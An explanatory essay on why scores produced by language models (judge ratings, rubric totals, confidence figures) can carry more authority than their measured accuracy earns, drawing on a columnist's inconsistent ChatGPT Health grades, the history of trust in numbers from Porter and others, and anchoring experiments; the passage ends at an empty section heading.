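# How numerical scores lend unearned authority to model judgments

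## What a model's score is and how it is produced

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give a judgment in sentences or as a score, which is a number, percentage or letter grade that summarizes the judgment. Models now grade essays, rate other models' answers, score job applicants and attach percentages to their own claims. Readers may accept a score more readily than the same judgment in prose. Whether they should do so depends on how the model produced the score and how well such scores have matched the facts before.

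In January 2026 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, connected ten years of Apple Watch data to a test version of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions. The data held 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. Fowler asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, and it gave him an F. In his column, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, he says he panicked, went for a run and then sent the report to a doctor.

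The doctor flatly disagreed. Fowler's risk of a heart attack was so low that insurance would probably not pay for an extra fitness test to prove the grade wrong. After Fowler also connected medical records, the grade rose to a D. Fowler later asked again several times and got grades from F to B. Claude, a rival chatbot from Anthropic, gave grades from C to B minus.

Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute, called ChatGPT's analysis baseless. Much of the bad grade was based on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise. Independent researchers have found that those estimates can run low, by 13% on average. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Apple Health Integration Flaws Exposed in New Report* also attributes to Topol the broader objection that a chatbot that cannot assess health data accurately should not give grades at all, but in the column itself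 Fowler makes that point, by asking why the chatbots did not decline.

These results came from one person's trial of an unfinished product. OpenAI told Fowler that it could not reproduce the swings, and it began releasing the product to US users only in July (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Still, the F did not show the watch readings behind it or how much the grade would change on a second request. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* also reports a happier case. Amy Gleason, a US health official, said a clinical trial had turned her daughter away because of ulcerative colitis. When her daughter gave ChatGPT Health her medical records, it suggested that she had a different, slower form of colitis, which the trial did not exclude. Unlike an F, that suggestion is definite enough for a doctor to check against a biopsy report.

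### Judge scores

A judge score is a rating that a language model gives to a piece of work by a person or another model. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method. The evaluator writes a prompt that sets out the task (rate a summary of a news article), the criterion (coherence) and the scale (1 to 5). The model uses this prompt to write a list of evaluation steps. The evaluator then gives the model the prompt, the steps, the article and the summary, followed by a form with a blank after the word "Coherence", which the model fills in. Most systems in which the model writes out its score use a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, according to *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025).

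What goes into the blank depends on how such a model makes text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The number on the screen is usually just the most probable token. Liu and colleagues found two drawbacks in using that number directly. On some tasks one digit, such as 3, dominated the scores, and the models mostly wrote whole numbers even when the prompt requested decimals, so that many summaries tied. Their remedy was to multiply each possible score by its probability and add up the products:

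score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

Suppose the model gives one summary a probability of 0.1 for a 2, 0.6 for a 3 and 0.3 for a 4, so the average score is 3.2. For another summary, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and the average is 2.8. If the model outputs only its most likely score as text, both summaries get a 3.

The extra digits do carry information. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested judges on pairs of answers for which the human preference was known. In 92 of 120 comparisons, the average predicted that preference more accurately than the most probable token did. They also found that a judge that writes out its reasoning before the score spreads its probability over fewer numbers. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored single answers from one test set, writing out the reasoning first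 reduced the standard deviation from 0.103 to 0.039, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Accuracy often dropped too, even though a narrower spread looks like greater certainty. Wang and colleagues think this happens because the model settles on one line of reasoning, so the score no longer reflects its initial uncertainty.

A printed score of 2.59, the example in *G-EVAL*, is therefore an average of five whole numbers, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, and not a measurement to the nearest hundredth. The average also depends on how it is calculated. GPT-4 did not then expose its token probabilities, so Liu and colleagues ran the prompt 20 times and used the frequency of each score instead. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) describes a variant that goes through the tokens from most to least probable and stops at the first one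 that is not a number.

### Rubric totals

A rubric breaks one judgment into several. A person or a model writes a list of criteria, a model checks the work against each one, usually with a yes or a no, and a formula adds up the results. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the total as the sum of w × v over all criteria, where w is the criterion's weight and v is 1 if the work meets the criterion and 0 if not. The weights add up to 1.

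A weighted rubric score depends on the verdict for each criterion and on the weights, which reflect someone's opinion of what matters. An essay rubric might give a sound argument a weight of 5, good use of evidence 3 and correct spelling 2. An essay that meets only the first two criteria then scores 80%, and one that meets only the last two scores 50%. With equal weights and the same verdicts, both essays score 67%.

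Weighting every criterion equally is also a judgment about what matters, though it can look neutral. Yang and colleagues describe a case where an answer that gets the capital of France wrong outscores one that correctly names Paris, because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing and all criteria count the same. In *PanCanBench* (2026), which tests models on questions about pancreatic cancer, rubric writers instead assign each item up to 10 points according to its clinical importance and can deduct up to 10 for misleading content.

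When two answers score closely, one doubtful verdict can decide which wins. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an anxious user asking for interview advice. The model wrongly credits the curt answer with an empathetic tone, so that answer beats the warm one by 4/5 to 3/5, against the human preference. The total doesn't show that tone is harder to judge than format.

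Rubric arithmetic also produces decimals. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives an example with seven equally weighted criteria that allow half credit. The answer met one, partly met three and missed three, so dividing its 2.5 points by seven gave a total of 35.71 out of 100. The nearest possible totals were 28.57 and 42.86.

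### Confidence figures

A confidence figure is a model's stated probability that its answer is correct. The simplest way to get one is to ask the model, which then writes something like "Confidence: 0.78" after its answer, generating the number the same way it generates any other text. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, caution that such a figure may reflect a learned style of communication more than what the model knows.

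An evaluator with access to token probabilities can compute a score from them instead of relying on the model's self-description. One formula, given in *Auditing the Judge* (2026), applies to prompts that call for a yes or no verdict. It divides the probability on the "yes" tokens by the combined probability on the "yes" and "no" tokens. If "yes" has 0.54 and "no" has 0.36, the score is 0.60. The printed verdict would be "yes" whether the score was 0.60 or 0.99.

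Many commercial services hide those probabilities, so evaluators rely on repeated sampling instead. If an evaluator asks the model the same question ten times and seven of the answers agree, the score is 0.7. Answers can agree in different words, so some methods that Wang and Zhang review use a second model to decide whether one answer implies another. Sampling measures how consistent the answers are, so a model can score 1.0 by giving the same wrong answer all ten times. Confidence scores that models state directly also have errors, and are often too high.

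### Reliability, validity, calibration and equal steps

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing give the same score. A model that gives an essay a 4 on three separate occasions is reliable in this sense, while one that grades the same heart anywhere from F to B is not. Researchers often express reliability as a coefficient between 0 and 1. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the example of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects true differences in quality and 30% is measurement error.

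A standard coefficient that measures how consistently checklist items rank answers depends on the answers as well as the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists. The coefficient was 0.5223 on the model's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct verdicts, which by construction contain no marking errors. When Zhu held the judge's error rate at 4.72% in simulations and varied only how much the answers differed in quality, the average coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. To learn about the judge alone, an evaluator has to vary the prompt or compare the verdicts with ones known to be correct.

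Validity is how far a score supports the interpretation and use that people make of it. This definition follows the professional standards for educational and psychological testing, which Shepard (2016) describes as a consensus after a century of disagreement. A model that scored essays by their length would be perfectly reliable, but its scores would not be a valid measure of argument quality. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests validity by checking whether a judge keeps its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone, and changes it when a small edit alters that quality. Evidence that a score is valid for one use does not show that it is valid for another, and slides on the standards from the US National Institute of Statistical Sciences (NISS, 2015) call for separate evidence for each use. For example, a score may help students revise their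 drafts even though no evidence supports using it to refuse them a place.

A model is calibrated when the probabilities it states match how often its claims prove true. About 80% of the answers to which it assigns 0.8 should be correct. Wang and Zhang distinguish calibration from the ability to rank answers. If a model states 0.99 for every right answer and 0.95 for every wrong one, its scores separate right from wrong perfectly, but anyone who reads 0.95 as a 95% chance of being right will be misled, because every answer with that score is wrong.

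Any score may come from a scale that only ranks or from one with equal steps. On a scale that only ranks, a B is better than a C and a C better than a D, but nothing fixes the distances between them. On a scale with equal steps, the move from 1 to 2 represents the same amount as the move from 4 to 5. Averaging assumes equal steps. If one essay gets a 3 from each of two judges and another gets a 1 and a 4, the first has the higher average, 3 to 2.5. Relabeling 4 as 8 and 5 as 9 keeps the order the same but puts the second essay ahead, 4.5 to 3. Unless somebody has shown that the steps on a 1-to-5 scale are equal, the average of several scores depends partly on the choice of labels.

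### Unearned authority

Deference means moving one's judgment towards someone else's because they gave it. Deference is not wrong in itself, and refusing to defer to a good instrument is also a mistake. A score's authority is unearned when people defer to it more than its demonstrated accuracy warrants. Unearned authority is therefore the gap between actual and warranted deference, and experimenters can measure both.

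Suppose a teacher would give an essay 60 out of 100, but sees that a model gave it 80 and settles on 75. The teacher has moved 15 of the 20 points toward the model's score, which gives that score a weight of 0.75. Suppose also that, measured against a panel of experienced markers, the teacher's typical error is 10 points and the model's is 15. If their errors are independent and neither tends to mark high or low, the most accurate weight for the model's score is the teacher's squared error divided by the sum of the two squared errors. This weight is 100 / (100 + 225), or about 0.31, which gives a mark of 66. The teacher's 75 is nine points higher because the teacher gave the model's score more authority than it had earned, though staying at 60 would have given it too little.

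The calculation requires a measurement of the model's error on similar work. If nobody has measured that error, the score may still be accurate, but nobody has shown that it is accurate enough to defer to. Nobody had measured the error of Fowler's F, and the closest thing to a check on it was a doctor's opinion.

Fowler might have been just as alarmed, and gone for the same run, if ChatGPT had written that the heart data looked poor, so the episode does not show that the letter grade caused the alarm. Experiments can test whether people defer more to numbers than to prose by keeping the judgment fixed and changing only its form. To find out whether model scores deserve the deference they get, auditors have to compare them with known answers and later outcomes. People might trust a number no more than a sentence and still trust both too much, so answering one question does not settle the other.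 Even with clear evidence of excess deference, a school or an employer would still have to choose between restricting the scores and validating them better.

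## Historians and sociologists on why numbers are trusted

One explanation for why people defer to numbers is that a number seems to come from nobody in particular. If a teacher writes that an essay is weak, the student can suspect dislike, tiredness or prejudice. A mark of 52% looks like the result of a procedure that would have led another teacher to the same mark. Rival explanations are that people find numbers easy to use, or that outsiders can check them. The case for the first explanation comes mainly from historians and sociologists, who have studied why governments and professions adopted numerical rules, often over the objections of their own experts.

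### Porter's argument from distrust

Theodore Porter, a historian of science at the University of California, Los Angeles, made that case in the book *Trust in Numbers* (1995). A shorter account, *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996), uses "objective" to mean impersonal, and an objective result need not be true. A profession that the public trusts can treat numbers as one input to its judgment, but one that powerful outsiders distrust has to follow published rules, because rules leave less room for favoritism and give officials a defense when critics accuse them of it. Porter therefore uses distrust to explain why a profession binds itself to strict calculation. Accountants would work with numbers even without that distrust, as anyone who deals with money does.

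Porter uses taxation as an example. A government could ask citizens to contribute their fair share, or let a body of experts decide what each person owes. Porter concedes that the experts might do better than the tax code, but bills would vary from place to place, and taxpayers would soon suspect the experts of abusing their power. People put up with the code because it limits what any official can do to them, which is a good reason to accept a rule but has little to do with whether the rule gives the most accurate answer.

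Rules can also be fairer. In an interview with Florin in *The Greatest Number*, Porter describes a welfare system in which a few officials decide who gets help by their own sense of who needs it. Even without ill will, they may respond to the suffering of people near them, and applicants who seem different lose out. A rule that takes no account of who is applying protects those applicants.

Porter also argues that numerical rules did not spread simply because they are the mature way to do science. If they had, physicists should have been the first to adopt formal rules for drawing conclusions from statistics, but researchers in the social and biological sciences adopted them earlier. Psychology took up the rules through educational testing and through parapsychology, the study of supposed powers such as telepathy. Claims in parapsychology were so suspect that its researchers needed any evidence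 of objectivity they could find. High-energy physicists depend heavily on what they know of one another's reliability, according to the account of Porter's last chapter in *In Numbers We Trust*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. The contrast may also exist because psychologists and sociologists study varied populations, which suit statistical methods, as Porter partly concedes.

### Actuaries and accountants who defended judgment

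Actuaries calculate what an insurer should charge and how much it must hold to pay future claims, but in Victorian Britain they opposed numerical rules. By 1853 promoters had projected 311 new insurance companies under recent company law, and only 96 were still in business, according to *The Third Period of Assurance*, a September 1853 article in The Spectator. After alarming stories of unsound and fraudulent companies, a parliamentary committee took evidence on how the government could tell a sound insurer from a bad one.

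Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024), a blog post on *Trust in Numbers*, quotes Porter's account of the testimony. Experienced actuaries from reputable companies told the committee that their methods could not give precise answers and that a company's soundness depended on judgment and discretion. Uniform state rules, they said, might produce "uniform errors". A decade earlier, Charles Ansell had told another committee that the post of government actuary would probably go to a brilliant mathematician fresh from university, who would have no experience and no sound opinion on a practical matter like an insurance premium.

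The actuaries also argued that too much openness would alarm the public needlessly, and they proposed private understandings in place of explicit standards. They largely got their way. When their journal reprinted the committee's findings as *The report from the Select Committee on Assurance Associations*, its editors noted with satisfaction how closely the recommendations matched resolutions the profession had passed that April. Porter credits this success to the profession's standing. The Spectator's article suggests that the companies' record also helped, since the committee had found attempted fraud in only a few notorious cases and no company had yet failed to pay a lawful policy.

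American accountants made much the same argument in the 1920s and 1930s and lost. Their leaders said that figures alone never give investors enough information and often mislead them, that accountancy is an art of interpretation, and that the public would do better to rely on professional judgment. Regulators feared that without standard categories, investors would lose confidence in company accounts. The profession set up its own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, from dictating everything. In 1941 one accountant, Walter Wilcox, was still protesting that costs "give a false impression of accuracy". Porter thinks the accountants lost because courts and regulators did not trust them to say what the numbers meant. The two episodes illustrate his argument, but comparing them is a weak test of it because they differ in many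 other ways, including the country, the century and the kind of regulator.

### The Army engineers and the cost-benefit ratio

The US Army Corps of Engineers builds dams, levees and harbor works. From 1902, a review board within the Corps had to certify projects as beneficial before they went to Congress, and by the 1920s the board expected benefits to exceed costs, according to the US National Academies. *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter by Porter, reports that others usually accepted the Corps' numbers on its authority alone. The members of the congressional committees that oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts.

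The Flood Control Act of 1936 made this standard a legal requirement. Before Congress could authorize a flood-control project, the Corps had to find that the project's benefits exceeded its costs. Spending on water projects rose enormously in those years, and opposition grew with it. Electricity companies objected to public dams that generated power, and railroads objected to waterways that would take their freight. Both sent representatives to hearings that had previously been friendly, and asked how the Corps had drawn its samples, forecast canal traffic, calculated the savings over other transport and chosen its interest rate. The electricity companies also complained that the Corps had ignored how demand for power varies over the day. The objectors stopped few projects, but their questions made it hard for the Corps to defend a figure by appealing to its own discretion.

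Rival agencies did more damage. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build the same large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the Corps was to build it if the benefits were mostly flood control, and the Bureau if they were mostly irrigation. Each agency measured the benefits by its own method, and their results contradicted each other. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fight lasted more than a decade.

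To avoid more such fights, the agencies tried to agree on common methods. When negotiation failed, they turned to economic theory for principles that none of them could dismiss as a rival's habit, and brought in academic economists to apply them. Porter (2007) stresses in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem* that engineers had been practicing cost-benefit analysis before economists joined them. The Corps had plenty of people who could calculate, but they did not standardize their calculations until outsiders forced them to.

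This history is good evidence for Porter's claim about why institutions adopt strict rules, but weaker evidence that putting a number on something makes people believe it. Neither agency accepted the other's figures on the Kings River. The railroads and electricity companies also attacked the Corps' numbers, which made the Corps spell out its methods. That fits the rival view that numbers deserve trust because opponents can examine them.

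### Mechanical objectivity and trained judgment

The engineers and accountants Porter describes aimed for what historians call mechanical objectivity, which means following rules that leave no room for personal judgment. Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison trace this ideal in *Objectivity* (2007) through scientific atlases, which are collections of reference images, such as plants, skeletons or clouds, that show scientists what to look for. Eighteenth-century atlas makers tried to draw the typical specimen and left out the flaws of individual ones. Mechanical objectivity took hold in the mid-19th century with mechanical ways of making images, especially photography, according to a review of the book in American Scientist.

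Daston and Galison open with the British physicist Arthur Worthington, who spent years drawing the splashes of falling drops as brief flashes of light revealed them. His drawings showed regular shapes. When he managed to photograph the splashes in the 1890s, the shapes were lopsided, and it became clear that he had corrected what he saw as he drew. The camera could not adjust a splash to fit an idea of a perfect one. Scientists who held to the new ideal of recording without such corrections printed photographs with their blemishes rather than retouch them, even where a skilled drawing would have shown the structure more clearly. They regarded this restraint as a moral duty as well as a technical one.

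By the early 20th century many scientists had found the ideal too strict. An untouched X-ray or brain-wave recording is of little use to someone who cannot tell a sign of disease from normal variation, and experts could often tell them apart without being able to write down a rule. In response, scientists developed an ideal that Daston and Galison call "trained judgment". Frederic and Erna Gibbs, for instance, published an atlas of brain-wave recordings in 1941 to train readers to make diagnoses by criteria that the Gibbses openly called subjective. The actuaries had defended a similar kind of judgment before Parliament. Scientific authority has therefore not always depended on removing human judgment, and an experienced judge may be more accurate than any existing rule when the pattern is complicated.

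### What a common scale hides

Before anyone can apply a numerical rule, someone has to put unlike things on one scale. Espeland and Stevens (1998), in *Commensuration as a Social Process*, call this commensuration, the comparison of different entities according to a common metric. The essay rubric with weights of 5, 3 and 2 is a small example, since it lets good evidence and correct spelling together exactly offset an unsound argument. Anyone who uses the total accepts that exchange, though few teachers would defend it if a colleague described it in words.

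Espeland and Stevens treat commensuration, or measuring different things on a common scale, as a form of power, because whoever sets the scale decides which differences count. People sometimes refuse to have what they value measured this way. Espeland studied a dam that the Bureau of Reclamation wanted to build in Arizona, which would have flooded much of a Yavapai reservation. Many Yavapai residents held that their land had no price, so a higher estimate of the dam's benefits could not address their objection. Most scales don't meet this kind of refusal. For example, applicants use law-school rankings, which Espeland also studied, even though they put very different schools in a single order.

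The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016) traces how global indicators are made. These are numbers or ranks that sum up a complicated condition so that outsiders can compare countries. One of Merry's cases is the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which sorts countries into tiers by how well their governments' efforts against trafficking meet standards in a US law. Someone who sees only a country's tier can easily mistake it for a measure of how much trafficking happens there. Merry also found that the makers of indicators rely on data that already exist and that people who have worked on earlier indicators have the most say over new ones, but readers can't see either of these influences in the finished ranking.

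The same pull toward available data affects cost-benefit analysis. Nguyen (2024), in *The Limits of Data*, points out that a planner can readily document how a new overpass will speed up traffic and bring business downtown, while other effects are harder to document. Some inputs are simply decisions. In *Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from a 2026 book, Nguyen takes an example from Porter, in which a 1948 cost-benefit analysis valued recreation at a national park at 12.5 cents per visitor per day. Suppose a project costs $1 million, brings $900,000 in other benefits and will attract 600,000 days of visits. At 12.5 cents a day, the ratio of benefits to costs is 0.975, and the project fails. At 25 cents, it is 1.05, and the project passes. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the result depends on somebody's opinion of what a day in a park is worth.

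The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses "objectivity laundering" to mean passing a value judgment through so much correct calculation that it looks like a fact, which helps explain why a reader might miss the judgment. An earlier paper by Nguyen, *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), explains why the reader might not look for it. People have limited time, so they need a signal that they have investigated a question enough. Things usually feel clear when people understand them, so people use the feeling of clarity as that signal. Anything that produces the feeling without the understanding will end their inquiry too early. A single score can do this because it is short, is easy to compare with other scores and shows no unresolved questions. People can also go on to adopt a metric's values as their own, which Nguyen calls value capture.

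Nguyen's argument is philosophical and rests on plausibility. It also has exceptions, such as Fowler's F, which was very clear but prompted more questions. This may be because it was a bad grade with personal consequences, and a comfortable B might have ended the inquiry. A score can also feel clear without seeming impersonal, even to someone who knows which colleague made it up. Nguyen's mechanism therefore fits equally well with the view that numbers are easy to use, which experiments on comparison can test more directly.

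### A formula and a model compared

Body mass index is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in meters. For someone who weighs 70 kilograms and is 1.75 meters tall, it is 22.9 every time, whoever calculates it. Anyone can read the rule and object to it, for example because it counts muscle the same as fat. The index may be a poor guide to health, but the person who calculates it cannot change the result to favor a friend, so it has the impersonality that Porter's officials wanted.

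When a language model gives an essay 7 out of 10, the score looks mechanically objective, but it lacks the rule-following that justified trust in such numbers. The token probabilities behind it depend on billions of numerical settings that the model acquired in training, and nobody can read those settings as a rule for marking essays. If the model picks its tokens partly at random, which chatbots usually do, a second request may bring a different mark, as Fowler found.

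A model is a very long formula, but not one that outsiders can use to hold anyone to account. An operator can remove much of the variation in its scores by turning off the random choice of tokens, but consistent scores can still be prejudiced, as a human marker's can. A model also doesn't really remove human judgment. It learned from text that people wrote and, in many cases, from their ratings of its answers, so their preferences may affect the score and, unlike with a human marker, the student doesn't know whose judgment to question.

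A fixed prompt and rubric restore some of the protections that Porter's account values. Suppose a school settles on one version of a model, one prompt and one weighted rubric, and publishes the prompt and rubric before the students write. Every student then faces the same criteria, anyone can redo the addition, and a teacher can't raise the weight on spelling to help a favorite. A student who thinks the weights are wrong, or that the model has misjudged one criterion, can say exactly where the mistake is.

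The reasons for trusting numbers apply more to a rubric's total than to the verdicts that go into it. Nguyen cites the historian Mary Poovey on double-entry bookkeeping, an accounting method that spread among merchants in the 16th century. It had strict rules for processing figures, and anyone could check the sums. But no rule determined the value a merchant first entered for the goods in the warehouse, which could come from experience, guesswork or invention. The visible rigor of the later steps made that first figure more credible. In a rubric, the model's verdict that an argument is sound is like the merchant's valuation. If the verdict is wrong, as it was for the curt interview advice, adding up the scores correctly does not fix it.

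Human markers who use a rubric also have to decide whether an argument is sound. Porter says much the same of accountants, whose gray suits and routine computations conceal many acts of judgment, and concludes that rule-following is always a matter of degree. So it would be unfair to fault a model's rubric score for not being a pure calculation. The model may follow the published rules more closely than a single human marker does.

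The model's scoring within each criterion is closer to trained judgment. It has learned from many examples to respond to patterns, and nobody can state the rule it uses. People still had reasons to trust a radiologist's trained eye. The radiologist had learned under supervision, colleagues could question a reading, and over the years they saw how often the readings were right. A model's score could earn trust in a similar way if someone compared enough of its past scores with reliable answers. A decimal point or percentage sign can't replace that comparison, but it may well make readers less likely to ask for it.

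### What the view predicts

Porter's cases show that institutions adopted numbers, but not what any individual believed. An official can cite a favorable ratio as protection without being convinced by it, and a member of Congress who wants a dam has reason to welcome any figure that supports one. Porter does think that people take such numbers to heart, and in the interview with Florin imagines a student who had felt pretty smart, gets 1100 on the SAT, the American college admission test, and decides otherwise. The example is hypothetical, and the student might have reacted the same way to a teacher's blunt remark. The studies also do not yet provide a common test. *The Sociology of Quantification* (2018), a review of eight books by authors from at least four disciplines, found that good work was plentiful but formed "a genre, not a subfield".

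Still, experiments could test this view. If people trust numbers because they look impersonal, they should adjust their own judgment further toward a mark of 52% when they believe a formula produced it than when they believe a teacher chose it. A job applicant who expects prejudice from interviewers should also give more weight to an automated score than one who expects a fair hearing, even if both know equally little about the score's accuracy.

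The prediction is less obvious for language models. A model's prose and scores both come from a machine, so both may already seem impersonal. If impersonality is all that matters, a score should add little authority to a judgment the model could state in words, unless the number makes readers think the model applied a rule. Readers should also defer less to a score once they learn who picked the weights or see the score change on a second request. If they defer just as much, they must have some reason other than its apparent impersonality.

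## Experiments on anchoring, precision and ease of comparison

Psychologists have shown that people's estimates drift toward a number they have just seen, even when it comes from a wheel of fortune or a pair of dice and they have no reason to trust it. A score may therefore not need to look impersonal to affect its readers. People also prefer advisers who give exact figures, and when they choose between options, they give extra weight to whatever appears as a number. Of these effects, only the preference for exact advisers clearly involves trusting someone.

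### Anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. An experimenter first spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 in front of them. Participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated it by moving up or down from that number. On the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25 percent in the group that got a 10 and 45 percent in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the difference.

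Psychologists call this anchoring, and the number people see first is the anchor. A simple index measures its strength:

anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 would mean that the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 would mean that the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. The index compares two groups, so it doesn't measure how far any one person moved. The teacher's weight of 0.75 does measure one person's move, from an earlier opinion of 60 to 75 after seeing a model's 80.

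The index comes from Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), who also chose their anchors more systematically. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs classic experiments with AI systems as participants, describes their design. A first group of 53 students estimated 15 uncertain quantities without seeing an anchor. The researchers used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for another 103 students, whose estimates moved toward the anchors on all 15 questions. Some students might have believed these anchors, unlike numbers from a random spin.

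Klein and colleagues repeated four of the questions in the Many Labs project (2014), which ran the same experiments on more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. *Privacy-preserving Meta-analysis through Low-Rank Basis Hunting* (2026) lists the four: the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born per day. All four showed anchoring, with larger effects than in the original study. Many well-known findings in psychology have replicated much less well in other laboratories.

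These questions are trivia, and people who know little about a subject might rely on any hint they are given. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack therefore tested German legal professionals in *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006). In one experiment, participants read about a shoplifting case and set the prosecutor's demand in months by rolling a pair of dice, which were loaded to total either 3 or 9. Those who rolled a 9 gave an average sentence of about 8 months, and those who rolled a 3 gave about 5. The index is therefore a little higher than the wheel's. Participants had little reason to mistake the total for a prosecutor's considered opinion, since they had rolled the dice themselves.

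The answers didn't affect any real defendant, and one small experiment can't show how judges behave in court. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues combined the studies on legal decisions in a 2021 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* reports that the average effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in studies without one. The researchers also found some signs that journals had favored positive results, and preliminary evidence that legal expertise and the relevance of the anchor change the size of the effect.

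### Why anchors work

Tversky and Kahneman attribute anchoring to insufficient adjustment. Someone who starts at 65% and thinks that is too high moves down but stops too early. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) describes this as a shortcut that spares people the effort of properly incorporating new evidence. People can even anchor on a number they produced themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave other students the same product in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320, but the median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, presumably because the first few steps from the left give a larger number in the descending version.

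Mussweiler and Strack proposed instead that an anchor changes which evidence comes to mind. A teacher asked whether an essay deserves an 80 looks for reasons why it might, and then remembers the good paragraphs better when choosing a mark. Other psychologists think people take the number as a hint. If an experimenter asks whether Chicago has more than 5 million people, a participant can reasonably suspect that 5 million isn't absurd. This explanation is harder to apply to Tversky and Kahneman's wheel and the loaded dice, where the number appeared random, though a participant might still wonder why anyone would ask about a meaningless number.

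These explanations suggest different remedies for a teacher who sees a model's score. If the score leads the teacher to look for evidence that fits it, the teacher could list the essay's weaknesses before settling on a mark. If the teacher treats the score as a hint, evidence that the score is worthless should remove most of its effect. Neither remedy would do much for a teacher who starts from the score and stops adjusting too soon, but marking the essay before seeing the score might help.

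The evidence does not clearly favor one explanation of anchoring. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues reasoned that people with less time to adjust should stay closer to the anchor, but they could not confirm this in four studies with 898 participants. In the two studies where participants answered on a visual scale or by choosing between two options, the anchoring effect disappeared. They recommend discarding the current version of the adjustment model, although they still think such models have the most potential. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* varied many features of the task among 1,968 participants, and its results were easier to reconcile with adjustment than with selective recall. Anchoring grew stronger when people had to keep something else in mind, and weaker when the anchor carried less information about the answer. Weber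 and Röseler (2025) conclude that the effect is very robust but that its causes are still unclear.

In the largest summary so far, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten combined 2,601 results and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which stayed large after they corrected for extensive publication bias. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, when it measured something different from the quantity in question, or when people only happened to see it. The wheel experiment is therefore not typical, although it is the most famous demonstration of anchoring, because its anchor was a random number. Anchors usually have more influence when they could be informative, as a model's mark could be for a teacher grading the same essay.

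Averages of this sort need care because, as Simonsohn (2015) points out in *“The” Effect Size Does Not Exist*, the effect depends on the subject, the person's expertise and how informative the anchor seems, and nobody can say how much each possible experiment should count. For example, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, examined 53 studies of how much people would pay for something or accept to give it up. Early studies had reported strong anchoring effects, but later ones found weaker and less consistent effects. So an index of 0.36 from a question about the United Nations is no guide to how many marks a score will add to an essay.

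*Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (2022) describes an earlier experiment closer to the teacher's situation, in which researchers anchored participants by showing the value of a code metric next to the code they were trying to understand. A model's rating often appears beside the work in the same way. Language models can show anchoring too, though in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) found effects ranging from a strong pull toward the anchor to a strong push away from it, depending on the setup.

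Anchoring makes unearned authority harder to measure. A teacher who raises a mark from 60 to 75 after seeing a model's 80 may respect the model's opinion, or may have moved partly because 80 was on the screen. An experimenter could separate the two effects by showing some teachers an 80 that they know is random. If the anchoring index from the wheel experiment applied to essay marks, teachers who saw a random 80 would mark about 11 points higher than teachers who saw a random 50. None of that difference would be deference, because the teachers had no opinion to defer to, but the student would still get the wrong mark.

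*Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, by Röseler, Weber and colleagues, examined more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that the available measures cannot reliably identify people who resist anchors, so they are a poor basis for choosing who does such work. Changing the task looks more promising, since both *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* and the metastudy found weaker anchoring after interventions designed to reduce it. Their results differ on paying people for accuracy, which was associated with weaker anchoring across the published studies but had little or no effect in the metastudy's direct test.

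### Exact figures and meaningless equations

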